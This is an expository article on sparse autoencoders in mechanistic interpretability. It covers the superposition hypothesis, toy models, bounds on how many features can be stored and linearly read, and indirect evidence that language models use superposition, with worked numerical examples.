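# Superposition and partial decomposition: why a sparse autoencoder isolates some concepts and not others

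## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts that a person can name. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers by examining its internals. According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model stores more variables than it has dimensions, so the variables overlap. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate these variables, with uneven results. Some concepts get a unit of their own, while others are scattered over several units, blended with their neighbours or missing.

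### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The models discussed here are transformers, stacks of layers that carry one vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately and, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), are mainly responsible for extracting properties of the text.

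An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, an activation from the residual stream has 512 numbers. Researchers can also take activations from inside an MLP layer, where each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. That function acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers a reason to look for meaning in single neurons that doesn't apply to single coordinates of the residual stream. However, neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

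Perhaps the meaningful unit is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of coordinates that need not line up with any single one. We read a direction out of an activation by taking the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The classic evidence for directions comes from word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector turns a male word into its female counterpart. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. They also separate a strong claim, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak claim, that they represent some of them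 this way. The strong claim has known counterexamples, and these are a problem for a sparse autoencoder because it can only output sums of directions.

### Concepts, features and latents

Researchers use "feature" to mean several different things, and much confusion about sparse autoencoders comes from mixing up these meanings. Arabic script is a good test case for these meanings.

A concept is a property of text that a person can name and label, such as "written in Arabic script". This one is easy to label because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard. A feature is a variable that the model itself represents, which researchers usually assume to be a direction in activation space. The model may have a feature for Arabic script, or for something wider (non-Latin scripts) or narrower (the Arabic definite article), and researchers have no list of the model's features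 to check. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on a one-layer transformer, and one of these latents fires mainly on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active.

However, in a random sample of text, the latent did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different latent fired in exactly those places. At least two more latents also respond to Arabic script. Several latents therefore respond to one concept, and it is unknown how many features the model has for it. Bricken and colleagues called the learned units "features", as most early work did. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) switched to "latent" to distinguish what the autoencoder learns from what the model is supposed to contain.

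### Probes, precision and recall

When researchers know the concept in advance, they can look for it more directly with a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations. The probe learns an offset and one weight for each coordinate, and it classifies the concept as present when the weighted sum is high enough. An ordinary probe can use every coordinate, so its success does not show whether the concept is represented in one coordinate or many. A k-sparse probe can use only k units, which may be neurons or latents. If a probe with k = 1 does as well as one with no limit, a single unit carries about as much information about the concept as a linear probe can extract. Gurnee and colleagues ran k-sparse probes for more than 100 concepts on the neurons of seven models.

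Accuracy is a poor score for rare concepts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens begin with S, and that a latent fires on 80 tokens, 60 of which begin with S. A classifier that never fires would be right 90% of the time. Three other scores are more telling:

- Precision is the share of the unit's firings that are correct, here 60/80 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires, here 60/100 = 0.60.
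- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.67, and is high only if both are.

High recall with low precision suggests that a unit responds to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns when the probe's labels mark all French text. These inferences depend on the test data. For example, Gurnee and colleagues note that if all the counterexamples for a politician probe are random tokens, the probe cannot distinguish "politician" from "person".

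A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even from networks with random weights. And a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained to play the board game Othello, in which linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when distinguishing "black stone" from "white stone", but 99% when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone".

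### The sparse autoencoder

A probe needs labels, and therefore a list of concepts to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values z, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most latent values to zero. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The output is thus a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are active, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss which, averaged over a very large number of activations, has the general form

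loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty S, weighted by λ, that grows as more latents are active or as their values rise. The two terms conflict because, with a dictionary of fixed size, a more accurate reconstruction generally requires more active latents.

Three numbers describe a trained sparse autoencoder. Width is the number of latents, usually several times the dimension of the activation and sometimes thousands of times. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. At 0.8, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variance. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with 3,072 to 24,576 latents and an L0 of 16,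 32 or 64 on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Researchers also replace the original activation with the reconstruction in the running model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

The main designs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative latent values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest, which drives the weak ones to zero.
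- TopK keeps the k largest values on each token, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens can use many latents and others few.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the value becomes zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

The L1 penalty in the first design shrinks the latent values that the decoder needs, because the penalty falls whenever a latent value falls, even if the same latents stay active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also explains that halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. The usual way to prevent this is to hold each decoder direction at length 1.

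Each of these encoders is a single matrix followed by a cut-off, although stronger algorithms for the same problem exist. Bricken and colleagues chose this simple form partly because a more powerful method might recover information from the activations that the model's own layers, which are about as simple as the encoders, could never use. That argument is plausible, but according to Shi and colleagues it still needs to be settled empirically.

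### A reconstruction by hand

For example, a dictionary in two dimensions could have three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and no offsets. If the activation is x = (3, 4) and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of x with that latent's direction, the scores are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

If all three latents fired at these values, the decoder would return (6, 8), double the correct answer, because the third direction overlaps with the other two and the same content is added twice. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third latent, and its output, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), is exact. Firing only the first two latents, at 3 and 4, also gives exactly (3, 4). The table compares the options under an L1 penalty with λ = 1.

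| Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active latents | L1 penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 25 | 3 | 12 | 37 |
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The last row shows the shrinkage at work. Lowering the third latent from 5 to 4.5 makes the reconstruction worse and the loss better.

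### How the method came into use

Sparse dictionary learning dates from research on vision in the 1990s. Its wide use on language models began in the autumn of 2023 with two papers. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained autoencoders on two small Pythia models (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). A language model wrote a description of each latent and tried to predict from it where the latent would fire. By this measure, the latents were easier to interpret than single coordinates or the output of older decomposition methods, though the advantage nearly vanished by the final layer. One latent fired almost only on apostrophes, but other latents covered the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't".

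In October Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They wrote that a good decomposition would let researchers measure what each feature contributes to a given output, monitor a model for particular features, and change the model's behaviour predictably by changing the features' values. They reported that they had found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working and relied on inspection, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers.

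Sparse autoencoders grew larger in 2024. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, and Anthropic trained others with up to 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. By then, hopes for the method had come to include fixing hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents. Results since have been mixed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review large evaluations in which simpler methods did better at detecting a known concept or steering a model towards it, and argue that sparse autoencoders are strongest at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, as in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine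 Tuning* (2026), which relies on Gemma Scope 2, a successor suite for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### What the loss rewards

Sparse autoencoders have changed in design and size since 2023, but they are still trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that this goal is separate from recovering a particular structure. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with a latent for every possible activation, which could reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent and reveal no structure.

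The small dictionary above already has the problem. Suppose the model writes "begins with S" along (1, 0) and "is in French" along (0, 1). A French word beginning with S might then produce the activation (3, 4). Firing the latents for the two concepts adds 7 to the loss, while firing the third latent alone adds 5 or less. The loss is therefore lower when the "begins with S" latent does not fire on a word that begins with S. No term of the loss depends on whether a latent matches a concept, so a concept gets its own latent only where that also reconstructs the activations with a low loss.

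## The superposition hypothesis and the limits it sets on recovery

An autoencoder can give a concept its own latent only if the language model stores that concept in a form that can be separated from the rest. The superposition hypothesis describes how the model stores its features, and it has four premises:

- Each feature is a direction, and an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value.
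- There are more features than dimensions.
- Features are sparse, so only a few are active on any one token.
- A suitable readout can still recover the features' values with a small error.

The first two premises imply that some feature directions overlap. An m-dimensional space has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so with d > m features, some pairs of directions must have a nonzero dot product. A readout along one direction then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active at the same time, which is called interference. Sparsity keeps interference rare, and the fourth premise requires the remaining error to be tolerable.

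A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, though researchers often introduce superposition as the explanation for them. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. If we rotate both feature directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. Superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, which rotation does not change.

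### A toy model of storage

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, examined whether training produces overlapping directions in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list f of d artificial feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to restore it:

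h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance the researchers assign. The network stands in for the language model, with h as its activation, and the researchers know all the features in advance.

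In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen. When features were active less often, it stored more than five, in overlapping directions. As sparsity increased, the less important features were the first to share dimensions, forming pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the most important were the last. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features.

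The ReLU makes a difference when a single feature is active, which is the main source of loss once features are very sparse. The readout for any other feature then receives the dot product of the two features' directions. If this is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero and the overlap adds no error. If it is slightly positive, a negative offset can cancel it, although the offset also weakens genuine signals. Without a ReLU, both kinds of overlap add to the error, and the benefit of storing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it causes.

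Elhage and colleagues then used a network with two features and one dimension to study the change from dedicated to shared dimensions. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the share of inputs on which each feature was active from 100% to 1%. The network either ignored one feature and gave the other the whole dimension, or stored both in opposite directions. The switch between these solutions was abrupt because each has its own loss curve, and the best solution changes where the curves cross.

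With more dimensions there are more ways to share. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The result is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 0 for a feature that the network does not store. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, such as 2/3 (three directions forming a triangle) and 2/5 (five forming a pentagon). Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues report that other training objectives produce other shapes. In any arrangement, though, the fractions can't add up to more than m.

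Competition between features can leave one with no representation at all. In one experiment, five features that were each active on 5% of inputs formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Making one of them rarer moved the other four closer to it. Making it rarer still collapsed the pentagon into two opposite pairs, and the rare feature disappeared. No autoencoder trained on these activations could find the fifth feature, because the activations do not encode it.

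### Partial and full storage

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied when this happens in much larger toy models. They used 10,000 features, all equally important and equally frequent, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of nearly zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The share of features stored rose smoothly with network width until it reached 100%. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, yet they left some out, so superposition does not imply that a network stores every feature.

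The width needed for complete storage grows roughly as E log(d/E), where E is the average number of active features. For this experiment, the formula gives 50 × ln(200), or about 265 dimensions, multiplied by a constant that depends on how the feature values vary. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent, those features took up more space and complete storage required a wider network.

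Concepts in real text differ enormously in frequency, so if language models behave like the toy models, their activations may not represent the rarest features. When a concept has no latent, the sparse autoencoder may therefore have failed to isolate it, or the model may not represent it. A linear probe can help distinguish these cases, because if it finds the concept, the activations must contain that information. The toy models assume independent features, though, and real concepts often occur together.

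### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows what a readout can and can't recover. Suppose that two features are each either on (1) or off (0), independently of each other, and that the model stores them in opposite directions along a single dimension:

h = f₁ − f₂

We read the first feature back as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is on, h = 1 and the readouts are 1 and 0. If only the second is on, h = −1 and they are 0 and 1. If both are off, h = 0 and both readouts are 0. These readouts are all correct, but if both features are on, h is again 0 and both readouts are wrongly 0.

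At a firing rate of 5%, both features are on with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 tokens. ReLU(h) detects the first feature with a precision of 1, because it never fires when that feature is off, and a recall of 0.95, because the second feature cancels 5% of the first one's occurrences. Its average squared error is 0.0025. The first feature's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the readout explains about 95% of the variance.

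A linear readout can only multiply h by a number and add an offset. The best such estimate of f₁ is 0.05 + h/2:

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU readout of f₁ | Best linear readout of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The linear readout is wrong by 0.45 whenever exactly one feature is on, which happens 38 times as often as both being on. Its average squared error is 0.02375, exactly half the variance. Shi and colleagues show that this limit of one half applies at every firing rate, whereas the ReLU readout's error becomes negligible as the features get rarer.

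The limit applies to estimating a feature's value. The linear readout in the table detects f₁ exactly as well as the ReLU does when it is used as a classifier with a cut-off of 0.3. Shi and colleagues warn that a poor linear score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

Sharing the dimension also produces less error than giving all of it to the first feature and always reading the second as off. The total squared error is 0.005 with sharing (0.0025 for each feature) and would be 0.05 without it.

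### How much overlap is unavoidable

For any d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least

d(d − m)/m

where the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. To derive this, we put all the dot products into a d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them can differ from zero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal d/m and the rest are zero. That minimum is m × (d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

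For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Directions pointing to the vertices of a regular pentagon attain it. Each direction is at 72° to two of the others and at 144° to the other two, and the squared cosines of these angles are about 0.095 and 0.655. Each direction therefore contributes 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5, and the total is 7.5.

The total can be large even when each overlap is tiny. If a model stored 10,000 features in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, the bound would be about 185,000. This would be spread over almost 100 million ordered pairs, so the typical dot product could be as small as 0.04.

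The error this overlap causes depends on the readout. Suppose the five features of the pentagon are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Reading each feature by the dot product with its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5, which is worse than ignoring the activation and always guessing the average (an error of 5). Multiplying every dot product by 0.4 reduces the error to 3. No linear readout can do better, because its output can vary in only two of the five feature dimensions. In general, a linear readout of d uncorrelated features with equal variance from m dimensions explains at most a share m/d of the total variance. This share is half for the opposite pair above and about 5% for 10,000 features in 512 dimensions. Most of the remaining error is faint interference on features that are off, which a cut-off can remove.

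### Storing features and reading them

We can ask separately whether a model stores a set of features, whether a linear map can read them, and whether a more sophisticated procedure can. The answers depend mainly on k, the largest number of features that can be active at once.

Features are stored if different combinations of them always produce different activations. Three directions in a plane at 120° to one another fail this test because their sum is zero. The activation is the same whether all three features are equally active or all are off, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. If at most k features can be active, two combinations differ by a sum of at most 2k directions. With randomly chosen directions, such a sum is almost never zero in a space of 2k dimensions. Storage therefore needs few dimensions in principle, but two activations may differ too little to distinguish in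 practice.

Reading features from an activation is more demanding than representing them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, in which the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which one fixed linear map recovers every feature's value to within an error ε. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility needs at least about (k²/log k) log(d/k) dimensions and that about k² log d are enough, so the requirement grows almost with the square of k. Both bounds omit constants that depend on ε.

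The first of these results follows from assigning features to random directions. If every pair of directions has a dot product below ε/k, then k active features cause total interference below ε. A set of d random directions meets this condition in about (k/ε)² log d dimensions. Because d appears only inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

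The lower limit is harder to prove, because the readout directions may differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of dot products between the two sets. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most m. A known theorem implies that if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. It follows by a counting argument that some feature receives this much interference from 2k others. At least k of these shift its readout in the same direction, so activating those k together produces an error above ε.

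This proof also shows that linear access requires a feature's readout direction to be nearly at right angles to the other features' directions, but the feature directions themselves may be close together. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which a feature's readout direction is almost at right angles to its own feature direction. In a sparse autoencoder, a latent's encoder weights correspond to a readout direction and its decoder weights to a feature direction, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

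Sparse optimisation does better. Compressed sensing, a field that took shape around 2006 with work by Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others, recovers a sparse list from a small number of linear measurements. One of its methods, basis pursuit, selects the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that exactly reproduce the observed activation. About k log(d/k) dimensions are enough to recover k active features out of d, so the requirement grows roughly in proportion to k. However, the method works only if the feature directions are already known. The guarantee also requires every small group of directions to be close to mutually perpendicular, which is likely for random directions but may not hold for those of a trained model.

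The quadratic requirement for linear maps comes from demanding success on every combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes one set of active features and asks how often randomly chosen directions let a linear map read it. Some of the k interfering features then push the readout up and others push it down, so their combined effect grows with the square root of k, and about k log d dimensions are enough. The table gives these three expressions for a million features, using natural logarithms and omitting constant factors, so the columns are best compared by how fast they grow.

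| Active features (k) | Sparse optimisation, k log(d/k) | Linear map, one typical set, k log d | Linear map, every set, k² log d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 69 | 345 |
| 10 | 115 | 138 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 276 | 5,526 |

The omitted constants matter in practice. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 512 dimensions, if 20 features are active at a value of 1 and the overlaps are spread evenly and random in sign, the interference on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.19. Almost 50 of the 9,980 inactive features would then exceed a cut-off of 0.5 by chance, more than twice the number that are really active. By Vompa's formula, about 2,300 dimensions are enough to guarantee an error below 0.5 on all 10,000 features with 99% probability.

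These results matter for autoencoders because the usual encoder is a single linear map followed by a simple cut-off. Garg and colleagues prove that adding an offset and an increasing function such as a ReLU does not avoid the nearly quadratic limit, even if the readout only has to detect whether each feature is on or off. The ReLU did help with two features in one dimension, but it too failed when both were on. The limit applies to readouts that must never fail. Vompa's result is closer to practice, where an encoder may read a feature correctly on most tokens but miss it in particular combinations. However, it assumes that the features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together, and training could well make them related.

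### When nobody knows the directions

So far, whoever reads out the features has known their directions or chosen them freely. An autoencoder has to learn the directions from the activations alone. A method identifies the features if it recovers their directions up to order and scale. Identifiability theory is the study of when the data make this possible.

Accurate reconstruction alone does not identify features. For example, a model could store four features in a plane along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A ReLU autoencoder with four latents along these directions reconstructs every activation exactly. Rotating all the latents by 45° still gives exact reconstruction, but none of them then matches a feature. When the first feature alone is active at 1, the unrotated autoencoder uses one latent at 1, while the rotated one uses two latents at about 0.71 each. Their L1 penalties are 1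 and about 1.41, so in this example the sparsity penalty favours the correct directions. But the penalty can favour a wrong direction when two features are active together, as with the French word beginning with S in the previous section.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, set out a theoretical case for recovering features in two steps. The first is a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues on networks trained to classify. It says that such a network represents the variables underlying its data as a linear function of those variables, which would justify treating features as directions. But the theorem makes strong assumptions:

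- An invertible function generates the data from the underlying variables, which form clusters in a specified way.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss.
- The representation has as many dimensions as there are variables.

The last assumption rules out superposition, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that such theorems often assume dense variables, while the second step requires sparse ones.

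That second step is sparse coding, which alternates between estimating sparse feature values for a given dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to fit those values. Under suitable conditions the correct solution is provably unique up to order and scale, but the search can get stuck in a local optimum. Sparse autoencoders replace the compute-intensive estimation of feature values with one pass through an encoder, which Bricken and colleagues deliberately kept simple. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this simple encoder can't achieve the best possible recovery, along with experiments in which larger encoders recovered more.

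### Features that shrink or vanish

Even an autoencoder with the correct directions can return the wrong values. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified design whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights, with no offsets or sparsity penalty. The features never take negative values, and those that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular shapes such as triangles. They argue that under these conditions the feature directions themselves are an optimal dictionary, and they work out the values its latents return.

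In their first example, feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 share another in opposite directions. The features' true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2), and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2 is recovered at a fifth of its true value, and feature 3 is not recovered at all. Someone reading the latents would conclude that feature 1 was the strongest, when it was the weakest.

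In the second example, three features with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so each subtracts half its value from the readouts of the other two:

- Feature 1: 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3
- Feature 2: 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0
- Feature 3: 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3, which the ReLU sets to 0

Two of the three active features vanish.

These losses are only partly due to the autoencoder. In the first example, the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation as the true values, so no method could have recovered the true ones. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would also produce the second activation. A search for the sparsest combination without negative values would find them and so detect feature 2, which the autoencoder misses, but it would still miss feature 3.

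Cui and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder of this kind fully recovers all features only if they are so sparse that almost every activation contains at most one. Nothing then causes features to shrink or vanish. They also claim that the correct dictionary is then the only optimal one if there are as many latents as features. That claim is too strong for a loss without a sparsity penalty, because the cross rotated by 45° meets their conditions and reconstructs every activation perfectly. The examples of shrinking and vanishing do not depend on this claim.

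Their experiment with known features supports the same conclusion. They used a toy model of the kind introduced by Elhage and colleagues to store 200 features in 20 dimensions, then trained autoencoders with 200 latents on the resulting representations. When the features were sparser, each latent was activated by fewer of them on average.

As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues change the reconstruction error to give less weight to coordinates that seem to mix many features. They tested this on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, by scoring how well a written description predicts a latent's activity. The starting scores ranged from 72% to 80%, and the change raised the average by 3.8 percentage points. The latents became easier to describe, but nobody has a list of Pythia's true features to check whether they also became more accurate.

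## Whether language models use superposition

Researchers could count the features in the toy models because they had put them there. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so the evidence that language models use superposition is indirect. The evidence makes superposition likely, but each piece has another possible explanation. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped spread the idea argued that the field had misread its best-known examples.

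### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, first led researchers to suspect superposition. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But finding polysemantic neurons doesn't establish superposition, because a layer can have them even if it represents no more features than it has neurons.

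Rotation is the simplest counterexample, as with the two features turned by 45° in the previous section. Rotation may even be useful. To multiply x by y, a network can compute (x + y)² and (x − y)², subtract the second from the first and divide by 4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A few ReLU neurons can approximate each square. The neurons for (x + y)² respond when either number is large, so they look polysemantic, but the network has only two variables to represent and more than two neurons.

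A feature may also not be a direction. Suppose a network places the hours of the day around a circle and uses one neuron for the horizontal position and another for the vertical. Each neuron responds to many hours, but the network is storing one two-dimensional variable in two dimensions.

Compositional codes are harder to classify. Four neurons that each output 1 or −1 can label sixteen topics, and each neuron is then positive for eight topics that may have nothing in common. A linear probe can still detect any topic perfectly, because the dot product of the activation with that topic's pattern is 4 when the topic is present and at most 2 when another one is. Whether this is superposition depends on how later layers use the neurons, so sixteen successful probes in four dimensions aren't enough to establish it. There are four features in four dimensions if later layers use the four values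 separately, but sixteen sparse features in overlapping directions if they use the topics.

### Phrases spread over several neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in the MLP neurons of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their parts. The model receives the two words as separate tokens and has to combine them. Many individual neurons distinguished one of these phrases almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

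Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. The sum works because the other phrases differ from neuron to neuron. If each neuron outputs 1 for any of its phrases, the sum is 3 for the phrase they share and usually 1 for the rest. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two such phrases are never active together. This is the easiest case for superposition.

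The experiment is good evidence that models combine polysemantic neurons into more specific features. It is weaker evidence about the number of features, because 21 phrases are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues assume, plausibly, that a model has to recognise more phrases than it has neurons. They also found a clue to superposition in the weights. An idealised design that packs many phrases into few neurons needs large input weights and large negative offsets, and this combination was most common in the first quarter of the layers.

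A concept that takes several neurons to read may also be a composition of simpler concepts. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". As with "social security", a probe limited to one neuron would do badly and a probe with three would do well, but here each neuron has a single meaning.

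Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to have a single meaning. One fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Others fired almost only on French text, and setting such a neuron to zero raised the model's loss on French by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove a neuron has only one meaning, because a random sample of text may not include rarer text that also makes it fire.

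### Overlaps in the output layer

To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. There may be more than 50,000 of these vectors in at most a few thousand dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the dot products between these vectors in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After scaling every vector to length 1, they found that the average squared dot product fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the dimension.

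We should expect this from the bound in the previous section. Dividing d(d − m)/m by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives a minimum average squared dot product of (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is close to 1/m when d is much larger than m. For 50,000 tokens in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.0019, or a typical dot product of 0.044. But randomly chosen directions also have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so the measurement doesn't show that training arranged the vectors carefully. It also doesn't show that the activation holds 50,000 features, because these vectors are readout directions, and a model can compute any number of readouts from a few variables, as with the sixteen topics and four neurons.

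The way the loss changes with dimension is more informative. Liu and colleagues trained toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, and changed the training so that it pushed the feature directions towards either length 0 or length 1. This gave them control over how many features a network stored:

- With weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss came from those it left out. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs in proportion to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1).
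- With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from interference. It fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, up to an α of about 1.5.

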